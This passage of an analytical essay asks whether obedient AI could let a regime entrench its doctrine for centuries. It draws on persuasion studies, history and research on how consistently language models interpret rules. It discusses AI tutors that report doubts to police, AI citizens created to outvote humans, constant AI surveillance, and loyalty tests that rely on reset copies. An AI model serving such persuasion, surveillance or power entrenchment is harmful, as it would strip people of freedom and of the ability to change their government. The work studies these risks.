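AI can already teach well. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and one in a well-designed class. The students learned more than twice as much from the AI, in less time. But they were tested right after each lesson, so the study doesn't show how long the advantage lasted. Learning physics also differs from coming to believe in a doctrine, since a student can write an excellent essay on Marxism without being convinced by it.

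In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved participants' agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, an ordinary commercial model at the time, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. If the effect kept fading at that rate, almost none would remain after six months.

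A regime could repeat the conversation every month. If each conversation shifted a person by 10 points and 40% of any shift survived each month, the total shift would approach 17 points just after each conversation and fall to about 7 just before the next. More frequent conversations could produce a larger shift, though people might get bored and stop listening.

Some effects of persuasion last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered two months later. But the AI used mostly accurate evidence against claims that were usually false. A regime with a false doctrine would need its AI to persuade people of false claims, some of which they could check against their own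 lives.

None of these experiments lasted nearly as long as a childhood, so they probably understate what an AI could do if it talked to a child every day from the age of three, in a country where every other source agreed with it. But the volunteers had no particular reason to distrust the AI. Children who learn that their tutor reports doubts to the police will stop sharing theirs, and the tutor will then be answering objections they don't have.

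Better tutors could still make a large difference over several generations. In the earlier example, belief settled at a third of the population. If tutors raised the share of believers' children who adopt the belief from 80% to 95%, and the share of unbelievers' children who do so from 10% to 30%, belief would settle at 86%. But corrigible tutors would teach any new doctrine their controllers adopted just as effectively, and the old one could lose most of its believers within a couple of generations.

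### Populations designed to agree

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that regimes might eventually be able to skip persuasion. He expects most new beings created after AGI to be AI systems, whose designers can choose their preferences, and thinks parents will probably be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship are much more likely to support it, because somebody designed them to, than to secretly hate it, as people usually imagine. A ruler who was certain that his people would never rebel wouldn't need to watch them.

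A regime that can build obedient AI officials who keep their values for centuries can probably build AI citizens who do too. But if it isn't sure how well its officials hold their values, it can't be sure about its citizens either, and it would still have a reason to watch them.

Designing human children to hold a doctrine is far more speculative. Genes influence political attitudes, but through very many variants that each have a tiny effect. Choosing among these variants might make a child somewhat more respectful of authority in general, but that child would probably be just as respectful of a reformer who inherited the throne.

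Designed AI citizens could also stop a democracy from changing its government. Suppose a constitution gives AI citizens the vote, and a country of 50 million people creates 500 million of them, all sharing the current government's views. Even if every human later changed their mind, they would lose each election by ten to one. Obedient AI that enforced the constitution would protect this result, since everyone would have voted and nobody would have cheated.

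In his essay, MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and suggests that moral progress may partly work the same way. If parents and AI companies all chose to create beings who shared the prevailing moral views, they could entrench those views without a dictator planning or ordering it.

The German surveys suggest that a regime that designed each new generation would block an important source of change. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap between East and West narrowed mainly because younger people replaced older ones. But adults also change their minds, so the regime would have to prevent that too.

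### Whether anyone needs to believe

Past regimes needed believers mainly because they needed staff. When nobody believes in the official doctrine, few people will enforce it energetically, and the next leaders come from the same unconvinced population. Belief also made government cheaper, since people mostly obey laws they think are just, even without police.

Obedient AI would remove the need for staff who believe in the ideology, and cheap AI police would make it affordable to govern people who don't. If the AI followed a fixed text, the doctrine could keep guiding the state's decisions even if nobody alive agreed with it. The Soviet Union of the 1970s came close to this, but it depended on a Politburo that could change its mind. It also left people a good deal of freedom, because the officials who ran political meetings were as bored by them as everyone else. Boredom would not affect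 AI officials, which could insist that people carry out the meetings' resolutions.

If the AI is loyal to an office, popular belief still matters because it can influence the people who will later hold that office. They have spouses and friends, and they may notice that nobody around them takes the doctrine seriously. A ruling group could raise its children in isolation, but it would then have fewer candidates for the office and know less about the country it governs.

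Whether enforcement can replace belief also depends on the doctrine's purpose. A planned economy can run on machines and obedience, whether or not anyone believes in planning, but a church that exists to save souls through faith can't achieve its purpose by enforcement. If AI elders loyal to the rules of the 1630s had governed the New England churches, they would have rejected the compromise of 1662 and kept refusing to baptise the children of the unconverted. The founders' doctrine would have stayed unchanged, but the churches would have slowly run out of members.

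## Reinterpretation by officials, clergy and judges

The New England synod of 1662 proposed its new rule openly. A doctrine can also change while its wording stays the same, because the people who apply it read it differently. Sometimes officials know what an instruction means but bend it to suit their own interests or opinions. At other times they are loyal, but the text doesn't settle the case in front of them, so someone has to decide what it means. Obedient AI would do a lot to stop officials from bending orders, but it would do much less to settle questions the text leaves open.

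### How orders change on the way down

In 1542 Charles V of Spain issued laws to phase out the encomienda, a grant that gave Spanish settlers in the Americas the labour and tribute of native people. The official he sent to Mexico listened to the settlers and suspended the laws they hated most. The viceroy he sent to Peru insisted on enforcing them, and the settlers rebelled and killed him. Spanish officials had a formula for such orders, "I obey but do not comply", which let them accept the king's authority but set his order aside while they appealed to him.

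In the 1960s economists began to model how much of a leader's intention is lost as orders pass down a chain of subordinates. Tullock compared this to the game "whispering down the lane", in which he said errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain (quoted in Econlib). Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, added that officials interpret orders in whatever way benefits themselves, their department or a policy they hold sacred, and then pass their own version down. In a hierarchy with enough levels, what junior officials do may have nothing to do with what their leaders want.

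Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, put this into a formula. If each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what his superior intended, the fraction left after *n* handovers is *a*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *a* at 0.9, about 53% of the original intention survives six handovers, and with *a* at 0.999, 99.4% does. Williamson thought some loss would occur even if subordinates wanted the same thing as their superiors, because people garble messages. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and ended up with a recognisable cat.

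The formula assumes that nobody lower down can repair a mistake made higher up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend this assumption in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. They argue from a simulation that the leaders of every organisation eventually know too little to diagnose what has gone wrong. The assumption is reasonable for a whispered message, but a village official who can read the king's printed decree doesn't depend on the governor's summary of it. For much the same reason, Downs thought leaders needed extra channels that bypass the middle ranks.

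How much gets lost also depends on what the leader is trying to control. *Transmission Control through Organizational Hierarchy* used questionnaires from 215 departments and found that control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because local conditions determined it. A ruler can therefore probably get a grain quota to the villages mostly intact, but not instructions on how to treat the villagers, and most doctrines include many instructions of that kind.

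Obedient AI would remove most of this loss. Copies of one system have no departments to protect or careers to advance. A ruler could send his exact words to every copy at once, so no order would pass through six levels. Auditors could check any decision by giving the same case to a reset copy and comparing the answers. In 1978 the economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued that hierarchy need not limit an organisation's size if workers can't tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think this requires some bold assumptions about human workers. An AI official that can't tell a real case from a test would come closer to meeting Calvo and Wellisz's condition.

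Exact obedience isn't always good for the ruler. AI officials would have enforced Charles's laws in Mexico as strictly as the viceroy did in Peru, and Mexico might have revolted too.

### Usury

Medieval theologians defined usury as any payment demanded beyond the sum lent, however small. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied communion and Christian burial to notorious usurers. The Council of Vienne, which met in 1311 and 1312, told the Church to punish as a heretic anyone who stubbornly maintained that usury was not a sin.

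But the councils hadn't settled which payments counted as payments for a loan. Theologians first let lenders claim compensation for actual losses, and many later let them also claim the profit they would have made by investing the money instead. They called these grounds for compensation "extrinsic titles" because they came from the lender's circumstances, not from the loan itself.

Lawyers also designed contracts that worked like loans but weren't legally loans. In one, known as the triple contract, the investor joined a partnership, paid his partner to insure his capital, and sold his uncertain share of the profits for a smaller fixed sum. Each of the three agreements was arguably lawful, and together they gave him perhaps 5% a year on money he couldn't lose. In 1586, Pope Sixtus V condemned partnerships that guaranteed the investor's capital, but some theologians interpreted his decree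 as not covering the triple contract.

In 1745, after a dispute over bonds that paid 4% in Verona, Benedict XIV sent the encyclical *Vix pervenit* to the bishops of Italy. He restated the ban on usury in full, writing that a lender who asks for more than he lent commits usury even if the rate is moderate, the borrower is rich and the money goes into a productive business. But he also accepted that a lender could have grounds outside the loan itself for charging more, known as extrinsic titles, and that money could earn a return through contracts other than loans. He declined to rule on the Verona bonds, and both sides of the dispute could quote the encyclical in their favor.

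By the early nineteenth century French law allowed interest of 5%, and French priests disagreed about whether to absolve people who charged it. Several of them, and some of their penitents, wrote to Rome. In 1830 the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, replied that confessors should not trouble such lenders, provided they were ready to obey any later decision. It gave similar answers in later years without settling why the interest was lawful. The Church's 1917 code of law still ruled out profit from the loan itself, but it let lenders charge the legal rate unless that was clearly excessive. The 1983 code requires people who manage church property to pay loan interest on time.

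In *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957), the historian John T. Noonan argued that the Church's core teaching on usury had never changed. He said it was still a sin to profit from a loan without a just title, and only opinions about what counts as a just title had changed. By 1993 he was using usury as an example of a moral teaching that the Church had changed.

John Henry Newman gave the best-known defence of such changes in *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845). He wrote it while he was leaving the Church of England for the Catholic Church, and he had to explain why Catholics taught things that early Christians apparently had not. He answered that as new questions arise, a living idea has to change "in order to remain the same". He listed seven signs that distinguish a development from a corruption. For example, a genuine development keeps the original principles,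 follows logically from what came before, and protects earlier teaching instead of reversing it. Defenders of the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom make similar arguments.

Letting lenders charge interest as compensation for lost profit fits Newman's tests quite well. Once anyone with savings can invest them, nearly every lender gives up a real return, so the old principle now permits interest that it used to forbid. The replies of the 1830s fit less well, because Rome told confessors to stop questioning lenders without saying which ground justified the interest. A medieval confessor would have refused the same lenders absolution. If ideological continuity depends on what guides decisions, the usury doctrine developed for several centuries and has survived mostly in name since the 1830s. Newman thought that reliably telling developments from corruptions required an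 infallible authority, which makes the Church the judge of whether it has changed.

### From Mao's instructions to the Three Represents

In February 1977 China's main party newspapers promised to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. That left little room for reform, so the reformers used Mao's own philosophy to challenge his instructions. In May 1978 the *Guangming Daily* published an article called "Practice Is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth". A philosophy lecturer had drafted it, and colleagues of the reformer Hu Yaobang had revised it. Mao had written in 1937 that people test the truth of their ideas in practice, so if one of his policies had failed in practice, it was wrong by his own standard. The leadership endorsed the campaign that December, as Deng was gaining control.

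In 1981 the Central Committee went further and defined Mao Zedong Thought as the party's collective wisdom, excluding the errors of Mao's last years, including the theory behind the Cultural Revolution. A reformer could now reject much of what Mao had thought and remain loyal to Mao Zedong Thought.

In *Capital*, Marx used an example in which an employer needs eight workers to become a small capitalist. He was not setting a rule for private business, but Chinese economists and officials inferred from the example that a business with up to seven employees was honest individual labour and one with eight was exploitation. Nian Guangjiu, who sold melon seeds in the city of Wuhu, soon employed about a hundred people, and Deng advised his colleagues to wait and see. The state legalised larger private firms in 1988.

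The Chinese Communist Party's 1982 charter opened membership to workers, peasants, soldiers, intellectuals and "any other revolutionary". In 1989 the leadership ruled that owners of private firms couldn't join, because they exploited their workers. Jiang Zemin, the new General Secretary, supported the ban. In 2000 he announced the Three Represents, a doctrine that the party represents advanced productive forces, advanced culture and the interests of the great majority of the people. Private firms were by then among the most productive in the country, so it was hard to reconcile the doctrine with excluding their owners. Jiang proposed admitting them in July 2001. The party closed two Marxist journals that objected, and amended its charter in 2002 to admit business owners.

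Officials had also been enforcing the ban loosely. By 2000, around a fifth of private entrepreneurs belonged to the party, many of whom had joined before going into business. Local branches had little reason to expel the people who paid the most tax.

The Chinese Communist Party's charter still names communism as the party's ultimate goal. Reformers could argue that they had only postponed it, since Marx thought communism required a very productive economy. In 1987 the party declared that China was in the "primary stage of socialism" and would stay there for at least a century, counting from the 1950s. In practice, a goal this distant is hard to distinguish from one the party has given up. The doctrine on ownership and class seems to have survived only in name, while the doctrine on the party's right to rule has hardly changed.

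So the verdict depends on which principle was essential, and a regime that wrote its doctrine into AI would have to decide this in advance. AI officials loyal to the 1982 charter would have had to work out whether a factory owner could be a revolutionary, and they couldn't have settled that just by being obedient.

### How consistently AI reads rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked the language model GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. They told it that a deadly virus had caused a lockdown outside and that a couple insisted on going to the lobby. Trying to follow these laws, GPT-4 locked the couple in the lift. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning under the same laws that further confinement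 might do more harm than good.

He and colleagues then gave five models 56 rules adapted from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, along with real conversations to judge. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85%. Stronger models also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three frontier models of the time judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Many of the cases came from scenarios written to bring two values into conflict, so the models would probably agree more often on routine ones.

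A regime could avoid such disagreements by using a single model, but one model can also give inconsistent answers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that when leading models were repeatedly asked the same question from a real case, they sometimes gave different answers about which side should win. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 AI judges on four tasks and found that, on every task, they were less consistent when a request was reworded than when it was repeated unchanged.

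Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote rules for a counsellor in paired versions with the same meaning. Six inexpensive models changed their verdict between versions in 11 to 15% of cases. One Korean rule said that the counsellor must not finish without summarising. A model's answer correctly stated that he had summarised, but its verdict was that he had broken the rule. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of constructed cases. It also had more opportunity to reason, so its size may not explain the difference.

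*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) contains the most worrying result for a regime with a long legal code. The researchers asked six models whether an AI's answer broke a rule, showing them the rule first alone and then as part of a code of 57 rules. Almost every significant change was towards leniency. All six were more lenient about a rule that forbids an AI to pursue goals it hasn't been given. The models also became less consistent as rules were added. A model's verdict on the whole code contradicted its verdicts on the separate rules in 10–30% of cases with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

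Part of that rise comes from the number of checks. If a model wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time when it sees a rule alone, then 57 separate checks will produce at least one false report in about 44% of cases. But this doesn't explain why the models judged the same rule more leniently when other rules surrounded it. The lenient readings also aren't obviously wrong, since human judges are supposed to read a clause in the light of the whole statute.

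AI judges look much more consistent when the law is clear. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. In a 2026 lecture (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*), Posner reported that AI models were completely consistent in applying the rules on which state's law governs a case, while human judges varied and made some mistakes. He doubted that this made the models better judges, since law students also apply rules rigidly.

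Most of these tests included no human judges, who might have done worse. The remedies also look promising. Telling the models which method of interpretation to use reduced disagreement on the most disputed rules (He et al.), and training made a model more consistent (Liao et al.). Future systems will probably make far fewer slips like the one about the counsellor. But someone still has to choose the method, and an AI that reads "revolutionary" broadly will govern differently from one that reads it narrowly, even if both are consistent.

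### Asking the founders

A regime could try to leave such choices to its founders. MacAskill, in an essay for Forethought, proposes consulting the original AI that the regime built to understand its constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in a report for Forethought, also consider storing the founders' minds. They suggest that an institution with complex values might want one central interpreter. The other AI systems could then understand the doctrine imperfectly, as long as they could predict what the interpreter would say, wanted to follow it, and asked when they were unsure. This would keep officials in different regions from slowly developing different versions of the faith.

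Like any reset copy, the interpreter would depend on its briefing. Suppose the Church had stored the mind of a bishop who attended the Council of Vienne, and restored it in 1830. If officials told him that Christians were lending at 5% and expected absolution, he would probably call it heresy. If they first explained that anyone could now earn 5% by investing, and then asked whether a lender could charge for the income he gave up, he might well say yes. Both briefings would be accurate. If the Church briefed several copies differently and they disagreed, it would learn that the case was hard, but not which answer was faithful to the doctrine.

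Founders may also disagree with one another. In 1791, two years after the US Constitution came into force, Alexander Hamilton argued that it allowed Congress to charter a national bank, and James Madison argued that it didn't. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed the charter of a second national bank because he thought precedent and public acceptance had settled the question. A court that consulted a restored copy of his mind would get a different answer depending on whether the copy dated from 1791 or 1816. Madison had also written in 1788 that the meaning of new laws is unclear until a series of particular cases settles it, so he might tell the court to follow its own precedents instead of consulting him.

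Voting doesn't reliably solve this, even if every founder is consistent. Suppose a contract is usurious if it is a loan and the lender has no just title to the extra payment. Three founders consider a new kind of contract.

| Founder | Is it a loan? | Is there no just title? | Is it usury? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

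A majority of the founders thinks the transaction is a loan, and a majority thinks the lender has no just title, but a majority also thinks it isn't usury. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. A vote on the reasons would find usury and a vote on the verdict would not, so whoever chooses which vote the founders take also decides the case.

The founders will have had no view on some questions. A restored copy of a founder's mind can form one, as a living person would, and that view may be faithful to the founder's character, but it is a new decision. A regime that relies on such decisions still has a legislator, and its doctrine can keep developing in ways the founder didn't foresee when he agreed to be copied.

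### One misreading everywhere

Human judges make mistakes separately. If each of a thousand judges has an independent 10% chance of misreading a new law, about a hundred of them will misread it. Their rulings will conflict with those of the other judges, the losers will appeal, and a higher court will notice the problem. If all thousand are copies of one AI with the same briefing, there is a 90% chance that none of them misreads the law and a 10% chance that they all do. The average number of wrong rulings is the same, but when the copies are wrong, there are no conflicting rulings to reveal the mistake.

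The question of interest on loans reached Rome because French confessors disagreed about it. AI confessors would all have given the same answer, and perhaps nobody would have asked. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns of a similar loss in today's courts, where a model can present one reading of a disputed word as a fact about language, so that judges never consider the others. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) gives some reason to distrust such answers. It tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal terms and found that their answers varied with the form of the question and matched people's judgments moderately at best.

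A regime could keep several interpreters and settle their differences before any ruling took effect, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest. It would also have to decide whether the interpreters should follow earlier rulings. If they do, a small misreading becomes the basis for the next ruling, and the doctrine can gradually change a great deal, as it did with usury. If the regime instead restores fresh copies without knowledge of earlier rulings, mistakes don't build up in this way, but a contract that was lawful last year may be a sin this year because the new copy was briefed differently.

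When nobody can amend a text, interpretation matters more, because people who can't change the words have to argue about their meaning. The Torah cancels debts every seventh year, and Jewish law lets nobody repeal that rule. By the first century BCE, people were refusing to lend as the seventh year approached, which the Torah also forbids. The sage Hillel ruled that a creditor could hand his loans over to a court, which could still collect them. AI judges loyal to the Torah might have approved this to help poor people get loans or rejected it to protect those already in debt, and they would have been obedient either way.

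## Conquest, rivalry and the example of outsiders

In 70 CE, two or three generations after Hillel, a Roman army destroyed Jerusalem and its Temple. The priests who had run the Temple never regained their power, though rabbis elsewhere preserved Jewish law. More loyal officials would not have saved the priests, because the threat came from outside.

Outsiders have ended or changed regimes in four main ways. Some conquered them. Some competed so successfully that the rulers had to reform. Others lived better, which made a regime's own officials doubt their system. Outsiders were also often the source of new techniques that gave an advantage to people with different values.

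### Conquest

The Aztec empire was about a century old when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers. Most of the army that besieged its capital two years later came from Tlaxcala and other native cities that resented the Aztecs, and smallpox had already killed much of the population. The defenders still held out for more than two months. German soldiers also mostly kept fighting until the spring of 1945. Both armies stayed loyal and lost, so soldiers unable to defect would have made little difference. AI governors loyal to the Aztec emperor might have kept some subject cities from joining Cortés, but they would have had to hold those cities by force.

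Conquerors who object to a doctrine usually end it along with the regime. The Spanish pulled down the Aztec temples and banned human sacrifice, and the Allies banned the Nazi party.

Foreign intervention removed only 5% of the dictators in Svolik's count, which begins in 1946 and covers an unusually safe period. 80,000 Hours notes that hardly any state has openly tried to take over a large territory in the last fifty years, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a warning against relying on this. In Kokkonen and Sundell's older European data, foreign enemies conquered nine of the 11 states that never adopted primogeniture. A regime that wants to last for centuries should probably expect a risk of foreign conquest somewhere between the two.

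### Reform under threat

The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 and kept most foreigners out from the 1630s. They restricted gun-making so tightly that Japanese firearms hardly improved for two centuries. In July 1853 four American warships arrived near the shogun's capital and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government gave way the next year and began buying modern weapons.

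The lords of Satsuma and Chōshū wanted to expel foreigners from Japan. They overthrew the shogunate in 1868 and then copied foreign methods much faster than the shogun had. Within ten years, and without any foreign occupation, the new government had abolished the lords' domains and the samurai's stipends.

China's Qing dynasty was more reluctant to change. After losing two wars to European powers, it bought foreign ships and guns but kept most of its Confucian institutions. It lost a war to Japan in 1895, abolished the Confucian examinations in 1905 and fell in 1912. In both countries the old regime and the old doctrine ended within about seventy years of the first serious defeat or threat.

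If the shogun had had armies of loyal AI, Japan's lords could not have rebelled, and the shogun might have modernised the country and stayed in power. The seclusion policy would have ended anyway. Even AI loyal to the seclusion edicts of the 1630s would have had to use badly outdated cannon to fire on the American ships.

### Richer neighbours

According to Forethought, Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer societies were obviously "richer and happier". The best-known example is Boris Yeltsin, who visited a Houston supermarket in September 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves made him feel "sick with despair for the Soviet people". But he had broken with the party leadership two years earlier, so the visit can't have started his doubts. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence service for 14 years, must have known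 a great deal about western living standards, yet he helped lead the August 1991 plot to save the old order.

The evidence about ordinary people is better, and not all of it supports Caplan. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal didn't reach the area around Dresden or parts of the north-east. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this gap in coverage and formerly secret surveys to estimate the effect of the broadcasts. They found that western television made East Germans more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime. People watched it mainly for entertainment, which seems to have made their lives more bearable. Dresden may have differed from other regions in ways the study couldn't fully allow for, but regional figures on applications to emigrate fit the same pattern.

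Kern tested whether western television helped the protests of 1989 by showing East Germans that other people were protesting successfully. He compared areas with and without reception and concluded that it had not, The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reported. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, also found no evidence that it played an important role. They add that researchers don't yet have enough evidence to say how much the media affect protest under dictatorships. Comparing regions also can't show how western news affected the country as a whole, since people around Dresden, who lacked western television, could still get news from the radio and from relatives elsewhere.

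Television did apparently change some beliefs. In *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs* (2015), Tanja Hennighausen found that for years after reunification, East Germans who had been able to receive western broadcasts remained more likely to think that success depends on effort rather than luck. So the broadcasts may have weakened belief in part of the doctrine while making people more content with the regime.

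Yuyu Chen and David Yang describe an experiment on the same question in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. About half never activated it, and the rest hardly looked at foreign news. Chen and Yang then paid some students for correct answers to quizzes about foreign news over a few months. Those students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned more, became more pessimistic about China's economy and trusted the government less. They passed little of this on to other students, so Chen and Yang thought censorship could survive even if many people could get around it.

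These studies suggest that foreign news has little effect on people who have no reason to seek it out, but can change the minds of people who do. Diplomats, trade officials and future leaders have to follow foreign news for their work. None of the studies tested such people, so Caplan's claim about party members could still be right. The evidence for it, however, comes mostly from memoirs.

### Caplan's dilemma

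A totalitarian regime needs successors who believe in it. Caplan points out on Econlib that the regime can protect their faith by isolating them, but they will then know too little about foreign science, business and weapons, and the state will fall dangerously behind its rivals. If it lets them learn from abroad, they may stop believing.

North Korea has mostly chosen isolation. It is far poorer than South Korea, but the Kim family still rules. China has let millions of its people study abroad since 1978, and the Communist Party still rules, though it has given up most of Mao's economics. These cases suggest that exposure to other countries threatens a doctrine more than it threatens the regime, and that a regime can survive being backward if it has other protection, such as nuclear weapons.

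Caplan fears a world government because it would escape the dilemma. It would have no rivals to fall behind, and its future leaders would have no richer society to envy. According to 80,000 Hours, he also worries that fear of pandemics, climate change or AI could lead governments to adopt measures, such as widespread surveillance, that a totalitarian movement could later take over. 80,000 Hours agrees that this is a serious risk but thinks strong international institutions might be necessary to deal with those threats, and it doesn't say which danger is greater.

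A reader of Caplan's post replied that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so a would-be despot would lose his usual excuse for emergency powers. This would help a little, but rulers can also find enemies at home.

Obedient AI would weaken the dilemma even without a world government. AI officials could read every foreign journal, negotiate trade deals and study enemy weapons without wishing they lived abroad. The ruler's heirs could stay in the palace, but they would then depend on AI to tell them about the world, and they might give worse orders because they understood little of it.

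But states also fall behind for reasons other than ignorance. A doctrine that forbids profitable trade or wastes talent will keep a country poor however loyal its officials are. Foreign wealth would no longer demoralise those officials, but a richer rival could still fund an army strong enough to defeat their country.

### Techniques that favour new values

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how competition spread farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they usually won fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this future, but nobody could choose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably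 made people more willing to accept it.

Printing changed values differently, by affecting which ideas could spread. Gutenberg's press was working in Mainz by the early 1450s. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Rich, literate cities might have attracted both printers and reformers, so he used each city's distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of the press. Printers spread out from Mainz, so cities nearer to it were more likely to have a press for reasons unrelated to religion.

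This works only if distance from Mainz had no effect on a city's religion except through printing, after allowing for the city's other characteristics. That is hard to guarantee because the Reformation also began in Germany. Printing alone didn't determine a city's religion, since Venice was one of Europe's largest printing centres and stayed Catholic.

Most Protestant cities and territories became Protestant because a council or prince adopted the new worship. If AI loyal to the Catholic emperor had run every town hall, citizens could have read Luther at home while the town's churches stayed Catholic. Obedient AI might therefore protect an official doctrine from rival ideas spread by a new medium. It would not have helped the hunter-gatherers, who lost because they were outnumbered.

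Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect technology to disturb values less in future. One reason is that a society might eventually discover every major technology, a point they call technological maturity. They also expect values to affect what AGI does much less than they affect what people do. An AI that serves a church could run the same factories and use the same weapons as one that serves a company, so a new technique would rarely favour either.

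This seems right for doctrines about goals, such as spreading a faith, but less convincing for doctrines about means. If a doctrine forbids interest, guns or more capable AI, any AI loyal to it has to do without them, while its rivals don't.

### Keeping up with a rival's AI

Small differences in growth can become decisive much sooner if AI speeds up the economy. If a rival's economy grows at 3% a year and the regime's at 2%, the ratio of the rival's economy to the regime's increases about 2.7 times over a century. If AI raises these rates to 30% and 20%, the same change takes about twelve years.

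A regime with rivals therefore can't build one generation of loyal AI officials and copy them forever. If its systems can't be more than two years behind the best ones abroad, it has to replace its AI workforce fifty times in a century, and the officials' values could change with each replacement. It also has to copy or reinvent its rivals' advances, because an AI bought or stolen from a rival might have hidden loyalties.

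Upgrading also makes the loyalty tests harder. They rely on testers at least as capable as the system they examine. Forethought points out that an institution could guarantee this by never improving its AI, but a regime with a serious rival doesn't have that option. After thirty years of upgrades, the original reset copy would have to judge officials far more capable than itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making each new system only slightly stronger than its testers and giving the testers more computing power. This takes time, and a rival that skips some of the tests could get ahead.

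Competition might also end up determining everybody's values. Assadi imagines digital minds that can be copied and altered, and that slowly lose any interest that makes them less productive. Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* describes a similar future, in which the most ambitious and aggressive beings fill most of the galaxy. So even if rivalry undermines one regime's doctrine, it could still lead to a lock-in that no regime planned.

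Karnofsky thinks technology could largely remove some causes of change, including ageing, new generations, disorder and natural disasters, but is least likely to remove competition between societies. Assadi identifies three things that could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defence so strong that each state can ignore the others. If each had a 50% chance of failing to appear, given that the ones before it had failed, the chance of having none of them would be 12.5%.

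### The case for dominance

MacAskill writes in his essay for Forethought that one country or alliance will probably become much more powerful than all the others if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Growth would keep accelerating, so a small lead could soon become decisive. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months could be equivalent to several centuries of progress.

A slower acceleration could also change the balance of power. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that something similar could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. That last figure is too high, because a country that started at 15% and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would end up with about 76%. That would still be an enormous advantage, but Britain's rivals industrialised too, and Assadi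 accepts that several countries might accelerate at about the same time.

A country could also become dominant without a war. *How to make the future better* points to the solar system's unclaimed resources, which could provide about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country that took them first could then outgrow all the others.

Economic superiority might not be enough to dominate rivals that have nuclear weapons. Assadi thinks a coalition with 5% of the world economy might still have a lot of leverage over one with 95% if it could threaten a nuclear attack. The larger side would first need a reliable way to stop the missiles. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also doubts that any one power will get so far ahead. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, partly because a regime would have to dominate much of the world before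 it could entrench itself, though it calls its calculation highly simplified.

Once a regime was dominant, staying dominant might be fairly easy. It could ban AI better than its own, which would end the pressure to upgrade its systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping into space to start one there.

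Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider an extreme version in which one AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's output. They cite estimates that computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slow rate, the cost would be about $19 trillion a year after two decades, and at the fast rate it would be about $2 trillion a year after one. So watching everyone constantly was far too expensive in 2022, but might not stay so for long. Their main uncertainty is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power.

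### The case for strong defence

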